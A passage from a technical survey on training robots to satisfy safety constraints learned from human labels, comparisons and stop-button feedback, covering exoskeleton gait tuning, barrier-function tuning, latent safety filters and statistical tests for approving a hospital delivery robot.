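2. Among them, train one to reach states where the candidates disagree about some action.
3. Run that policy, ask the person about the disputed actions, and discard the candidates that the answers contradict.
4. Repeat, and finally train on the task reward using only policies known to be safe.

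The robot needs many runs but few answers. In the theory, the bound on the number of answers grows with $\log(1/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is how far the final policy may fall short of the best safe one, while the bound on the number of runs grows at least as fast as $1/\epsilon$. Halving $\epsilon$ therefore adds a fixed number of answers to the first bound but at least doubles the second. The bound on runs also grows with at least the fourth power of the run's length, which is about 130 billion for the corridor robot's 600 steps. A worst-case bound can be far above what a robot needs, but this one doesn't show that the method is practical for long deliveries.

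Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE on a small artificial problem with four actions and five steps per run. Over 7,000 runs, repeated five times with computer-generated labels, SABRE took no unsafe actions and ended close to the best possible return. Plain PPO ended with a similar return but took many unsafe actions. SABRE requested labels for roughly 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered, which is 70 labels if each step counts as one pair and 280 if all four actions at each step count. Its return was negative for most of training because it first explored a path that provided a lot of information about safety but gave little reward.

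Its safety guarantee holds only if the true rule is among the candidates and every answer is correct, because one wrong answer can eliminate the true rule. The guarantee also requires a policy already known to be safe everywhere. Bennett and colleagues suggest not moving as the safe policy for a cleaning robot. But a hospital robot that stands still may block a bed on its way to surgery, and a heavy robot cannot stop at once. Chirra and colleagues note that nobody had yet adapted the algorithm to complex environments.

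*Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto, 2024) removes the need for a known safe policy in every state. Its algorithm, LoBiSaRL, estimates the probability that an action is safe from a weighted combination of features. It takes only actions that it conservatively judges safe, and estimates how each one affects safety later in the run. For the corridor robot, this could rule out accelerating towards a blind corner, where the danger comes a few seconds after the action. However, the safety guarantee holds only with high probability. If that probability is 99% for each run, 10,000 training runs could still include 100 unsafe ones. The guarantee also relies on assumptions about how safety depends on the features and can change over time.

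### Stopping the robot before it collides

A supervisor with a stop button can prevent an accident and label the danger at the same time. How many accidents remain depends on how early the supervisor reacts. In the model by Poletti and colleagues, the chance of a stop $k$ steps before a certain collision with a cost of 1 is $1-\exp(-\alpha\gamma^k)$. If the supervisor decides independently at every step as the robot approaches, and the button works instantly, the chance that the collision still happens is

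$$\prod_{k\ge 1} e^{-\alpha\gamma^k}=\exp\left(-\frac{\alpha\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

With $\alpha=1$ and $\gamma=0.8$, the values Poletti and colleagues used for their simulated supervisor, 1.8% of such approaches end in a collision. With a more cautious supervisor ($\gamma=0.9$), about 0.01% do. But half of the cautious supervisor's stops come at least 25 steps before the collision would have happened, compared with 9 steps for the first supervisor, so they give a poorer idea of where the hazard is.

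Poletti and colleagues' robot had to reach a goal among five fixed hazards. It first trained for 500 rounds on the task reward alone, so it could hit hazards freely. It then had 100 rounds of interaction, with ten pieces of feedback in each. In a test of ten runs of 10,000 steps, the finished robot earned about five times as much reward as the best of three robots trained only on the task, one of which had trained for 5,500 rounds. Because the test took place after the feedback, it did not measure how many collisions the supervisor prevented during training.

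A supervisor can also block a single action and let the run continue. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) developed this approach in *Trial without Error*, where a person watched a program learn Atari games and replaced any action that would lead to a catastrophe. A classifier learned to imitate these decisions and then took over from the person. After about four hours of human oversight, the classifier prevented every catastrophe in games where the danger was simple to recognise. It reduced catastrophes but did not eliminate them in games where the danger was more complex.

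The main drawback is that the person has to monitor every action in real time, as Bennett and colleagues point out. In four hours, the person would watch the corridor robot take 144,000 steps, or 1.4% of a 10-million-step training run. If a dangerous moment occurred once an hour, the classifier would have four examples of danger to learn from. Saunders and colleagues estimated that their scheme would need too much human labour in more complex environments.

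### Judging runs that never happened

The robot could also show the nurse imagined runs. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2020) proposed this method, called ReQueST, in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. A network first learns from existing recordings how the environment responds to actions. ReQueST then uses this network to construct trajectories that would be informative to label, including dangerous ones. A person scores them, and a second network learns from the scores which states are good, bad or unsafe. The robot starts training on the task only after this. The original experiments used simulated users in a navigation task and a car-racing game.

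Rahtz and colleagues (2022) tried the method with human contractors in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. The contractors supplied the safe recordings and the judgements for a task in which an agent collects objects in a 3D world. The trained agent behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained by standard reinforcement learning.

Imagined runs reduce the need for accidents more directly than a stop button does, but the nurse's judgement is only as reliable as the prediction. A network trained on safe deliveries has no examples of the robot hitting anyone, so it might show the robot passing through a patient, or the patient stepping aside in time. The nurse can still call the run unsafe based on the approach before contact, which safe recordings cover better.

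### Stored data, simulation or supervised trials

PreSa trains only on stored recordings, so its training causes no new accidents. The hospital's own logs are the obvious first source of recordings, and Low and colleagues suggest labelling failures retrospectively, as they are discovered. But a careful robot's logs contain few unsafe runs, and no rule for choosing which runs to label can add more.

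Simulation can supply the missing trajectories. It suits the first several thousand runs, when the robot doesn't yet know how to steer, and nurses can label the simulated videos the same way as real ones. Its weak point is the simulated people, because if they always step aside, the robot will learn that it can drive straight at them.

Supervised trials can then correct what the simulator gets wrong, and training in simulation first leads to far fewer accidents. Suppose a supervisor misses 1.8% of dangerous approaches, each of which would end in a collision if nobody stopped the robot. If the robot learned from scratch in the corridor and made 1,200 such approaches, it would hit about 22 patients. If it learned in simulation first and then made 500 supervised deliveries, with a dangerous approach in 2% of them, the expected number of collisions would be 0.2. Those deliveries would take the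 supervisor a little over eight hours.

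## Human feedback on physical robots

No one appears to have learned a cost from human comparisons, trained a policy on it with constrained reinforcement learning, and then run that policy on a physical robot. Researchers have used people's judgements on physical robots in more limited ways, to choose comfortable gaits for an exoskeleton, to adjust how cautiously a four-legged robot passes obstacles, and to label the camera images in which a robot arm has spilled something.

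In some trials on physical robots, people's judgements defined what the robot had to avoid, while in others engineers wrote the constraint and people only tuned the robot's behaviour within it. A nurse who can only tune a corridor robot may make it more pleasant to meet, but cannot extend the constraint to cover a hazard the engineers forgot.

### Grading gaits in an exoskeleton

Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020), in *ROIAL*, had three non-disabled people walk in Atalante, an exoskeleton built by the company Wandercraft. Four numbers described each gait: step length, step duration, and the largest roll and pitch of the pelvis. With 10, 7, 5 and 5 possible values, there were 1,750 gaits to choose from. After each one, the wearer gave a grade:

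- **Very bad:** the wearer felt so unsafe or uncomfortable that they never wanted to repeat the gait.
- **Bad:** they disliked it but did not feel unsafe.
- **Neutral:** they would try it again.
- **Good:** they would happily walk this way for a long time.

The lowest grade marks what the paper calls the region of avoidance. The wearer could also say whether the gait was better or worse than the previous one, and these comparisons rank the gaits outside that region. A choice among four grades gives up to two bits of information and a comparison gives at most one, but a comparison can distinguish two gaits that have the same grade.

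The algorithm assumes that similar gaits feel similar. From the answers so far, it gives every gait $a$ an estimated value $\mu(a)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(a)$. With $b_1$ as the boundary between "very bad" and "bad", it tries only gaits for which

$$\mu(a)+\lambda\,\sigma(a)>b_1 .$$

Suppose the boundary is at 0, and a gait has an estimated value of −0.2 with an uncertainty of 0.5. With $\lambda=0.45$ the left-hand side is 0.025, so the wearer may have to walk with this gait. With $\lambda=-0.45$ it is −0.425, so the algorithm excludes the gait. Among the gaits that pass, the algorithm picks the one for which the wearer's answers should be most informative, meaning that the model's prediction of the answer is uncertain but the wearer will probably be sure of it.

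The paper gives $\lambda=0.45$ for the exoskeleton trials, so the algorithm could try gaits that its best estimate placed in the region to avoid. Li, Tucker and colleagues defend this optimism by distinguishing undesirable gaits from catastrophic ones. Earlier work on safe exploration treats every unsafe action as catastrophic, which makes its algorithms very cautious. A wearer can tolerate an occasional unpleasant gait, and the algorithm learns faster if it can risk one. The argument would not apply to a robot whose mistakes injure patients. In simulation, $\lambda=-0.45$ reduced visits to the region of avoidance without worsening predictions elsewhere, so the optimism may not have been necessary in the exoskeleton trials either.

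Each person walked with 40 gaits, 30 to train the model and 10 to test it, without knowing when the test began. Most predictions were within one grade of the wearer's answer, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. To spare the wearers, the test left out gaits that the model predicted would be very bad, so every prediction was "bad", "neutral" or "good". A model that always predicted "neutral" would also be within one grade unless the wearer answered "very bad". The test could reveal unsafe gaits that the model had classified as acceptable, but it could not reveal acceptable gaits that the model had wrongly ruled out.

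The wearers' grades defined the region to avoid, but only among gaits that engineers had already computed to be dynamically stable. The grades therefore add a limit on what feels safe to an existing limit on what keeps the machine upright. All three wearers strongly disliked gaits with the least pelvis roll and pitch, but they disagreed about step length and duration, so the limit was partly personal. An exoskeleton can adapt to each person because it has one wearer at a time, whereas the corridor robot needs a limit that suits everyone it passes. Li, Tucker and colleagues report a lot of noise in the grades and note that firm conclusions would require trials with people who are paralysed.

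### A barrier in one dimension

If engineers can write a limit down, they can enforce it with a control barrier function. This is a function $h$ of the robot's state that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside.

Suppose the corridor robot is driving straight towards a parked bed and must stay at least half a metre away. If the distance to the bed is $x$ metres, then $h=x-0.5$. Driving forward at speed $v$ makes $h$ shrink at the rate $v$. The barrier condition lets $h$ shrink only in proportion to how much of it is left:

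$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\alpha h,\qquad\text{which here means}\qquad v\le\alpha h .$$

With $\alpha=1$, the robot may drive at 1.5 metres per second when it is 2 metres from the bed, 0.5 at 1 metre and 0.1 at 0.6 metres. At 0.5 metres, the permitted speed is zero. Even a robot that always drives as fast as the condition allows gets ever closer to this limit without crossing it. A safety filter built on this condition replaces any speed from the policy that is too high with the nearest permitted speed.

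The number $\alpha$ sets how late the robot brakes. With $\alpha=3$, it may still be doing 1.5 metres per second at a distance of 1 metre. In theory this is just as safe, but a real robot takes time to slow down, and its camera may misplace the bed. Engineers therefore add safety margins. In this example, they change the condition to

$$v\le\frac{\alpha h-\varphi-a}{1+b},$$

where $\varphi$ allows for a robot that does not move exactly as commanded, and $a$ and $b$ allow for errors in the measured position of the obstacle. With $\alpha=1$, $\varphi=a=0.1$ and $b=0.25$, the permitted speed at 1 metre drops from 0.5 to 0.24 metres per second, and the robot stops 70 centimetres from the bed. If the engineers choose every margin for the worst case, the robot may refuse to drive through a gap that is wide enough.

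### Tuning a quadruped's caution

*Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control* (Cosner, Tucker and colleagues, 2021) used human feedback to choose $\alpha$, $\varphi$, $a$ and $b$ for a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot that had to walk to a goal between obstacles. Engineers wrote the safe set, and the user's feedback could not change it. Their $h$ is the distance to an obstacle, minus the radii of the robot and the obstacle, minus an allowance for the direction the robot faces.

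In each round the robot tried three settings, and the user compared them and labelled each one safe or unsafe. There were 13,310 possible settings, so the algorithm considered only those along a random line through the best one found so far and those it had already tried. It modelled the answers much as in the exoskeleton trials, but with two grades instead of four. This time $\lambda$ was −0.5, so a setting had to look safe by a margin of half its uncertainty before the robot would try it. In a test on artificial data, this rule made the algorithm try fewer unsafe settings and had little effect on how quickly it found a good one.

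The rule avoids unsafe settings but does not exclude them completely. Cosner and colleagues consider this acceptable because a barrier function still controls the robot when the setting is bad. They also capped the robot's forward speed at 0.3 metres per second.

The table shows the setting from a worst-case calculation and the settings the user preferred at each stage. The last column applies a formula from the paper to a tracking error $\delta$ of 0.2, meaning that the robot's actual motion may differ from its commanded motion by up to 0.2. If the measured obstacle positions are exact, $h$ can then fall at most $\delta^2/(4\alpha\varphi)$ below zero.

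| Setting | $\alpha$ | $\varphi$ | $a$ | $b$ | Largest overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case calculation | 2 | 0.5 | 0.065 | 0.485 | 1.0 cm |
| Preferred after simulation | 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.6 cm |
| Preferred after indoor trials | 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 cm |
| Preferred after outdoor trials | 5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 2.0 cm |

A guarantee against tracking errors therefore remains, although it is looser for the outdoor setting. The theorem covers measurement errors only if both $a$ and $b$ are large enough. The worst-case estimate for $b$ was 0.485, but the search never went above 0.05, so no setting the user could pick met this condition. The preferred settings have a much larger $a$, which may compensate for the small $b$ at such low speeds, but the theorem does not cover this trade-off. This gap could matter in practice, since the simulated camera error displaced the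 obstacles by 10 centimetres, five times the largest overshoot in the table.

With the worst-case setting, the simulated robot stayed safe but made no progress towards the goal. After 30 rounds of feedback, it walked between the obstacles with minor violations. The user was satisfied after seven more rounds in a laboratory and three on grass, a total of 30 runs on the physical robot. The preferred setting was also tried with other arrangements of obstacles. The paper gives no collision counts for the hardware and does not compare the method with an engineer tuning by hand, so the trial mainly shows that a user can find a workable setting in few runs.

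Tucker, Li and colleagues (2022), in *POLAR*, combine the exoskeleton and quadruped methods in one software toolbox. Their claim that the quadruped's tuning preserves safety guarantees is too strong, because Cosner and colleagues themselves say they relaxed the requirements of a provably safe controller.

The toolbox accepts suggestions such as "I would prefer a faster gait" as well as comparisons and grades. It treats a suggestion as less reliable than a comparison because the person may find the faster gait uncomfortable after trying it. Early versions also tuned the walking of two bipedal robots, AMBER-3M and Cassie, and of a powered prosthetic leg. In those projects, people's judgements selected gaits or controller settings and did not define a safety constraint.

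### Preferences inside formal driving rules

Engineers can also set all the rules themselves and use people's comparisons only to decide how the robot behaves within them. Karagulle and colleagues studied this approach in simulated driving. They wrote the rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about measurements over time, such as "always stay at least 2 metres from pedestrians".

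Every rule has a margin, which is positive if the car obeys the rule and negative if it breaks it. For a rule that must always hold, the margin is the smallest one at any moment of the drive. For two rules that must both hold, the overall score is the smaller of the two margins. The weighted version multiplies each margin by a positive number before taking the minimum:

$$\text{score}=\min(w_1 m_1,\ w_2 m_2),\qquad w_1,w_2>0 .$$

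Suppose each drive's score is its smallest weighted safety margin. One drive has margins of 0.2 for distance and 0.6 for speed, on a common scale, and another has 0.5 and 0.3. With both weights set to 1, the drives score 0.2 and 0.3, so the second ranks higher. If the passenger prefers the first, the learning algorithm can raise the weight on distance to 4, which changes the scores to 0.6 and 0.3 and ranks the first drive higher.

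Suppose a third drive comes too close to a pedestrian and has a distance margin of −0.1. Its score is negative whatever the weights, because a positive weight cannot change the sign of a margin. A passenger in a hurry therefore cannot make a violation acceptable by preferring it in comparisons. For the same reason, comparisons cannot correct a mistake in the rules. If the limit is 2 metres and that is too close for an elderly pedestrian, no number of comparisons will change it.

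### From labelled images to a filter that acts early

People's judgements had a larger role in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025), in which a robot arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. A formula for spilling would have to describe the soft bag, the gripper and every sweet, but a person can see from a picture whether there are sweets on the table.

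The method has four steps:

1. Record the arm's camera images and actions, and train a world model on them. One part of this network, the encoder, compresses each image into a list of numbers called the latent state, $z$. Another part predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action.
2. Label the images that show a failure. The researchers did this by hand.
3. Train a classifier $\ell(z)$ on the labels, so that its output is positive for safe images and negative for failures.
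4. Use the world model to work out which states lead inevitably to a failure.

The last step is necessary because the classifier reacts too late. By the time an image shows spilled sweets, nothing can be done. The method therefore computes a value for every latent state,

$$V(z)=\min\left\{\ell(z),\ \max_{a} V(z')\right\},$$

where $z'$ is the predicted state after action $a$. The value is the worst safety score the robot will encounter from now on if it does its best to stay safe. Control engineers call this kind of calculation Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis.

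Suppose the classifier's output $\ell$ is 1 for a safe image and −1 for a spill, and the arm has just jerked the closed end of the bag upwards. The sweets are still inside, so $\ell=1$. But if every possible action now leads to a spill, the best achievable future value is −1, and $V=\min(1,-1)=-1$. One step earlier, the arm could have lifted the bag gently instead, which would have kept the value at 1, so that earlier state has $V=1$. The filter checks the predicted value after each action the policy proposes. The value after the jerk is −1, so the filter blocks the jerk and substitutes the action it predicts to be safest.

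In a simulated task, the arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. The value became negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, and the classifier detected a failure at step 28, when they had fallen. The labels in this simulation came from a program that measured the blocks' angles.

The same simulation included a more conventional safety critic, which estimates the risk of a future violation and blocks any action above a risk limit. Over 50 runs, the unfiltered robot knocked a block over 36% of the time. The safety critic reduced this rate to 28% with a risk limit of 0.1. A limit of 0.05 reduced it to 22%, but the robot then failed to finish 70% of the runs. With the latent filter, the rate was 20% and the robot finished every run.

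### Results with the bag of sweets

For the physical arm, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,000 runs of random movement, 150 runs in which an operator picked up the bag safely, and 150 runs in which the sweets spilled. They then tested the filter on two policies trained by imitation. The weak policy had learned from demonstrations of lifting the bag by its closed end. The researchers had sealed the opening during those demonstrations, so none of them included a spill. The strong policy had learned to grasp the bag by the middle. Each policy made 15 successful grasps with the filter and 15 without it.

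| Policy | Runs with a spill, no filter | Runs with a spill, filter |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 11 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Strong | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

The difference for the weak policy is nearly three standard errors, which is clearer than the result of PreSa's human study. Its spills were also smaller with the filter. Three of the four were a single sweet and the largest was 24% of the bag, whereas without the filter the policy often spilled about 85%. The strong policy's results suggest that the filter did not interfere with good behaviour.

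The filter behaved similarly when an operator controlled the arm remotely. It stopped a sharp upward pull on the closed end, slowed side-to-side movements and did not interfere with a grasp by the open end.

The filter was trained only on red Skittles bags on a wooden table. Without retraining, it also prevented spills from green and purple bags and on a black tablecloth. It failed with both classic and peanut M&Ms. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder recognised the unfamiliar bags, but that the world model could not predict how their stiffer material would move. A hospital could face the same problem if it replaced a light cart with a heavy trolley. The predicted braking distance would be wrong, even though the old collision labels would still be correct.

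People's labels defined the constraint in this trial, and the engineers never wrote a formula for a spill. Because the labels are binary, one sweet on the table counts as a failure just as a whole bag does. The constraint therefore permits no spills during a run, whereas a threshold on total cost could permit some.

A new constraint also requires a new value function, a problem *AnySafe* (2025) addresses by making the constraint an input. In the paper, a robot arm swept small objects across a table with a brush, and an image supplied during operation showed where the objects must not end up. A person could choose the constraint through the image, but a program computed the training labels from the objects' positions, so no person taught the robot what counted as similar to the constraint.

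*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) uses constraints written in words. It includes a prompt for judging from a short series of images whether the robot has broken a constraint, with rules for difficult cases. For example, pushing something into a forbidden object counts as a violation, but touching harmless objects does not.

### When the world model is wrong

The filter can prevent only failures that the world model can predict. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on a simulated car that had never entered one of two forbidden areas. For a drive into that area, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place, so the filter treated the drive as harmless.

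Their remedy is to treat unfamiliar situations as failures. Several networks learn to predict the next latent state. They agree where they have plenty of data and disagree where they have little, which gives a measure of uncertainty, $u$. The new safety score is

$$\tilde\ell(z,u)=\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\},$$

with a positive scale factor $\kappa$. It is negative if the classifier recognises a failure or if the uncertainty exceeds $\epsilon$, a threshold that the researchers set with a statistical test on recordings they had kept out of training. The value calculation then works as before, and the robot avoids states from which it would be forced into unfamiliar territory.

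They compared the two filters over 1,000 simulated runs in which an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Labelled failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Labelled failures and uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

Adding uncertainty prevented a third of the remaining failures but led to five times as many interventions. In the hardware test, the robot arm played Jenga, pulling a block from a tower and placing it on top. The training data contained 480 successful runs, 90 failures and 150 runs of random movement without contact. Seo and colleagues then replayed 50 recordings that had ended in a collapse. The tower fell less often with the new filter than with the earlier one. Because every recording had ended in failure, this test does not measure how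 often the filter interrupts harmless work.

The statistical test limits how often the filter mistakes familiar situations for unfamiliar ones, but it doesn't limit the rate of collapses, and predictions can be wrong even in familiar situations. *When World Models Lie* (2026) therefore proposes correcting the filter while the robot is running. The robot compares each predicted latent state with the one it infers from its sensors, and the size of recent errors determines a set of states it might be in. The filter then uses the lowest value that the value function assigns to any state in that set. According to the paper, the comparison has to involve real observations because an earlier method checked the value function against its own training target, and the two can agree perfectly while both are wrong about the robot.

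Labels cannot fix every error either. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that the encoder may give a safe state and an unsafe one the same latent state. Suppose the corridor robot carries a closed cup that may be full or empty, and the encoder produces the same numbers for both. The filter then has to make the same decision about tilting the cup in either case, and if its designers want it to let very few failures through, it will block the tilt even when the cup is empty. Extra labels cannot help a classifier on top of a fixed encoder, because no classifier can separate identical inputs. The engineers would have to use the labels to train the encoder itself, or give the robot another sensor.

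### How close the hardware trials come

Of the hardware studies, the Skittles filter is the closest to the method that most of the simulated studies use. People's judgements defined the constraint, and the robot then satisfied it most of the time. However, people labelled single images, and the filter corrected already trained policies instead of training one to stay under a cost limit.

In separate work, Mestres and colleagues tested constrained training on hardware in humanoid and drone trials, but engineers wrote the constraint. In principle, a team could instead train a classifier on human labels, use it as the cost in constrained training, and then transfer the policy to the robot.

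Collecting failures would be harder for a hospital than for the laboratory, because a hospital cannot deliberately stage 150 collisions with patients the way the researchers could spill 150 bags of sweets. Dummies or padded obstacles could replace people in some recordings, though they would not step aside or stumble as a patient might.

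## Testing whether a learned constraint is strict enough

Before the corridor robot carries medicines past patients, someone at the hospital has to approve it. This person can't check the robot against the true cost, because nobody has written it down, and a policy that meets the learned constraint is still unsafe if the constraint is too loose. They could proceed as follows:

1. Record fresh deliveries by the finished policy, have people label them, and count each kind of mistake the learned cost makes.
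2. Choose a safety margin, and retrain if necessary.
3. Estimate how many labels are wrong.
4. Work out how high the violation rate could be, given the number of deliveries tested.
5. Compare the result with safety standards, and add protection that doesn't depend on the learned cost.

### Missed violations and false alarms

The learned cost can produce a missed violation, where an unacceptable delivery scores within the limit, or a false alarm, where an acceptable delivery scores over it. Suppose the nurse labels 400 new deliveries without seeing how the learned cost classified them.

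| | Nurse: unacceptable | Nurse: acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Learned cost over the limit | 12 | 38 |
| Learned cost within the limit | 8 | 342 |

The learned cost function matches the nurse's judgement on 354 of the 400 deliveries (88.5%). It misses 8 of the 20 unacceptable deliveries (40%) and wrongly flags 38 of the 380 acceptable ones (10%). A cost function that labelled every delivery acceptable would match the nurse more often, on 95% of deliveries, but would miss every unacceptable one.

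Comparing the total numbers of violations can also be misleading. The learned cost puts 12.5% of the deliveries over the limit, while the nurse rejects only 5%. Li and colleagues' rule for adjusting PbCRL's margin uses this comparison, so it would shrink the margin here, even though the learned cost misses two in five violations.

The miss rate matters most for patients, but it is the harder of the two rates to measure. With only 20 unacceptable deliveries, the 95% confidence interval around a 40% miss rate runs from 19% to 64%. The miss rate is even harder to measure for a safer robot, because it makes fewer unacceptable deliveries. If 1% of its deliveries were unacceptable, the nurse would have to label about 2,000 deliveries to find 20 unacceptable ones.

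### Why the recordings must come from the final policy

Suppose the corridor offers 100 kinds of shortcut, all unsafe, and the learned cost penalises 98 of them. In recordings where the robot takes each shortcut equally often, the learned cost misses 2% of the violations. During training, the robot stops taking the 98 penalised shortcuts but keeps taking the other two, which still save time and carry no penalty. The miss rate on new recordings is then close to 100%.

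Any method that maximises reward under a learned cost favours actions whose cost the cost network underestimates. As the robot improves, it also reaches new situations where the network is less reliable. New labels can correct the network's mistakes during training, but the final policy may have changed again since the last round of labelling.

The engineers should therefore stop training before they record the test deliveries and keep those recordings out of the training data. If they use the results to improve the cost function, they need new recordings for the next test.

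### Loosening or tightening the limit

If the test shows many false alarms, the engineers may want to loosen the limit. Chirra and colleagues did this in the Car Circle task, where RLSF overestimated the cost. With the original limit, their robot earned a return of 9.4, compared with 14.3 for the best run trained on the true cost.

Loosening the constraint is safe only up to the bias, the amount by which the learned cost overstates the true cost. A nurse could estimate the bias after training by labelling every step of some deliveries. Twenty deliveries have 12,000 steps, so labelling them at one second per step would take a little over three hours.

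However, that estimate applies only to the policy in the recordings. If the robot averages 4 wrongly flagged steps near the lifts, the bias is 4, and the engineers raise the threshold from 5 to 9. During retraining, the robot finds a route that avoids the lifts and has only 1 wrongly flagged step. It can now take 8 truly unsafe steps and still stay within the new threshold, although the true limit is 5.

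Plain Bradley–Terry training can instead understate the average cost. Li and colleagues tested whether a stricter limit would correct this on the Goal task. The true limit was 20, and they trained policies with targets of 20, 18, 15 and 10. With the target at 20, the true cost was 27.0. Stricter targets lowered the cost, but Li and colleagues report that these policies balanced reward and safety less well than PbCRL.

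Even when a stricter target would help, the engineers don't know how strict to make it. On Goal, the policy exceeded its target of 20 steps by 7, or 35%. A target of 13 would bring the true cost down to 20 if the excess stayed at 7 steps, but a target of about 15 would be enough if it stayed at 35%. Neither figure applies to other tasks, since the excess was 12% on HalfCheetah and zero on Walker2d. Li and colleagues also point out that people's labels contain the limit only implicitly, so in practice the engineers have no numerical limit to lower.

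Another option is to ask people to label more strictly. In simulations by Low and colleagues, changing the hidden limit that determined the labels clearly affected TraCeS policies.

| Task | Average cost, labels allow 50 | Average cost, labels allow 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 38.9 | 19.5 |
| Hopper | 47.9 | 17.1 |
| AntRun | 43.9 | 21.4 |
| CarRun | 49.9 | 23.3 |

Changing the target share of acceptable runs was less reliable. With 1,000 labelled runs and a cost limit of 25, Low and colleagues raised the target from 90% to 99%, which makes the training budget about ten times stricter. The average cost fell from 23.0 to 19.6 on AntRun and from 21.4 to 20.0 on CarRun, stayed at 18.0 on Hopper, and rose from 16.3 to 20.4 on Ant. With a target of 50%, the average cost exceeded the limit on all four tasks.

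A hospital could train several policies with different margins, have people label new deliveries from each, and pick the fastest policy whose share of unacceptable deliveries is low enough. It would then test that policy on another set of new deliveries. The hospital doesn't need to know the true cost to do this, but the procedure controls only the share of unacceptable deliveries, not the average cost.

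### When the labels are wrong

The table gives the full results of the test in which Low and colleagues flipped some of TraCeS's simulated labels. It lists the reward and then the average cost, which should stay below 25.

| Task | No errors | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,522, 16.3 | 2,607, 15.9 | 2,293, 24.4 | 2,346, 17.2 |
| Hopper | 1,426, 18.0 | 1,344, 33.9 | 1,373, 27.3 | 1,310, 49.0 |
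| AntRun | 494, 23.0 | 469, 21.0 | 364, 18.8 | 310, 25.8 |
| CarRun | 566, 21.4 | 544, 17.8 | 532, 11.7 | 457, 27.4 |

Low and colleagues report that the cost stays near or below the limit with up to 10% of labels wrong. Hopper is an exception, although its excess with 5% wrong is little more than one standard error. With 20% wrong, the results also varied much more. The standard deviation of the cost on CarRun rose from 4.8 to 35.7, so some trained policies must have far exceeded the limit.

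Low and colleagues expect labelling errors to make TraCeS more cautious, which would explain the lower rewards on AntRun and CarRun. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong and the network learns the label probabilities perfectly. Even a flawless run then has only a 90% chance of being labelled "acceptable". If the target is also 90%, the run's learned cost uses up the entire budget, and the multiplier keeps pushing the robot to be more cautious. The robot may still be unsafe, because wrong labels also make dangerous steps harder to recognise.

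Lin and Brown ran a similar test on their method of combining skills learned from overall preferences. As they flipped more answers, the robots became less safe, but task performance hardly changed. Lin and Brown suggest that the errors corrupt the information about safety but leave the robot with a wide enough range of skills for the task. Checking only task performance, such as whether medicines arrived on time, could therefore miss the effect of wrong answers. Training on fewer comparisons also reduced safety more than task performance.

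Wrong labels also affect the approval test. The hospital could check for this by staging 20 violations with a dummy and mixing the recordings into the test. If the nurse overlooks four, the hospital should assume that the nurse also misses about a fifth of real violations. Staged violations include only hazards that somebody has thought of, so it would help to have other people label some deliveries too, such as a wheelchair user, who may notice a danger that the nurse always overlooks.

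### How much 300 clean deliveries prove

Suppose the robot makes $n$ test deliveries without a violation. If its true violation rate is $p$ and the deliveries are independent, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

| Test deliveries | Violations | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
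|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

After 300 deliveries with no observed violations, the violation rate could still be as high as 1%, or about 146 violations a year at 40 deliveries a day. If the nurse overlooks a fifth of violations, that upper limit rises to about 1.2%.

The formula assumes that each delivery is an independent sample of the conditions the robot will meet. If the hospital made all 300 deliveries on quiet mornings, the result is weak evidence of how the robot will perform during visiting hours. Deliveries in the same crowd also tend to go well or badly together, so 300 of them may provide no more evidence than a much smaller number of independent ones.

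Testing several policies also weakens the evidence. A policy with a violation rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 deliveries without a violation. If the engineers test ten such policies and submit one that passes, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The hospital should ask how many earlier versions failed the test.

Simulation can supply more runs, but its results apply to the real corridor only as far as the simulator matches it. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) gives formulas for how much confidence is lost when the two differ, and for extending the bounds to allow for a given difference. As a simple example, if 1% of real deliveries involve events that the simulator never produces, all of those deliveries could violate the constraint. After 300 clean simulated runs, the bound on the real violation rate is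 then 2% rather than 1%.

### High-confidence tests of the average cost

If the constraint limits the average cost, the hospital needs an upper bound on the average. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, developed such a test for language models. They set some data aside and train the model under a deliberately pessimistic constraint, which requires the average cost plus an allowance for uncertainty to stay under the limit. They then use the data they set aside to calculate

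$$U=\bar C+t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m},$$

where $\bar C$ is the average cost of $m$ samples, $s$ is their standard deviation, and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution. If $U$ is within the limit, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developers can go back to an earlier model.

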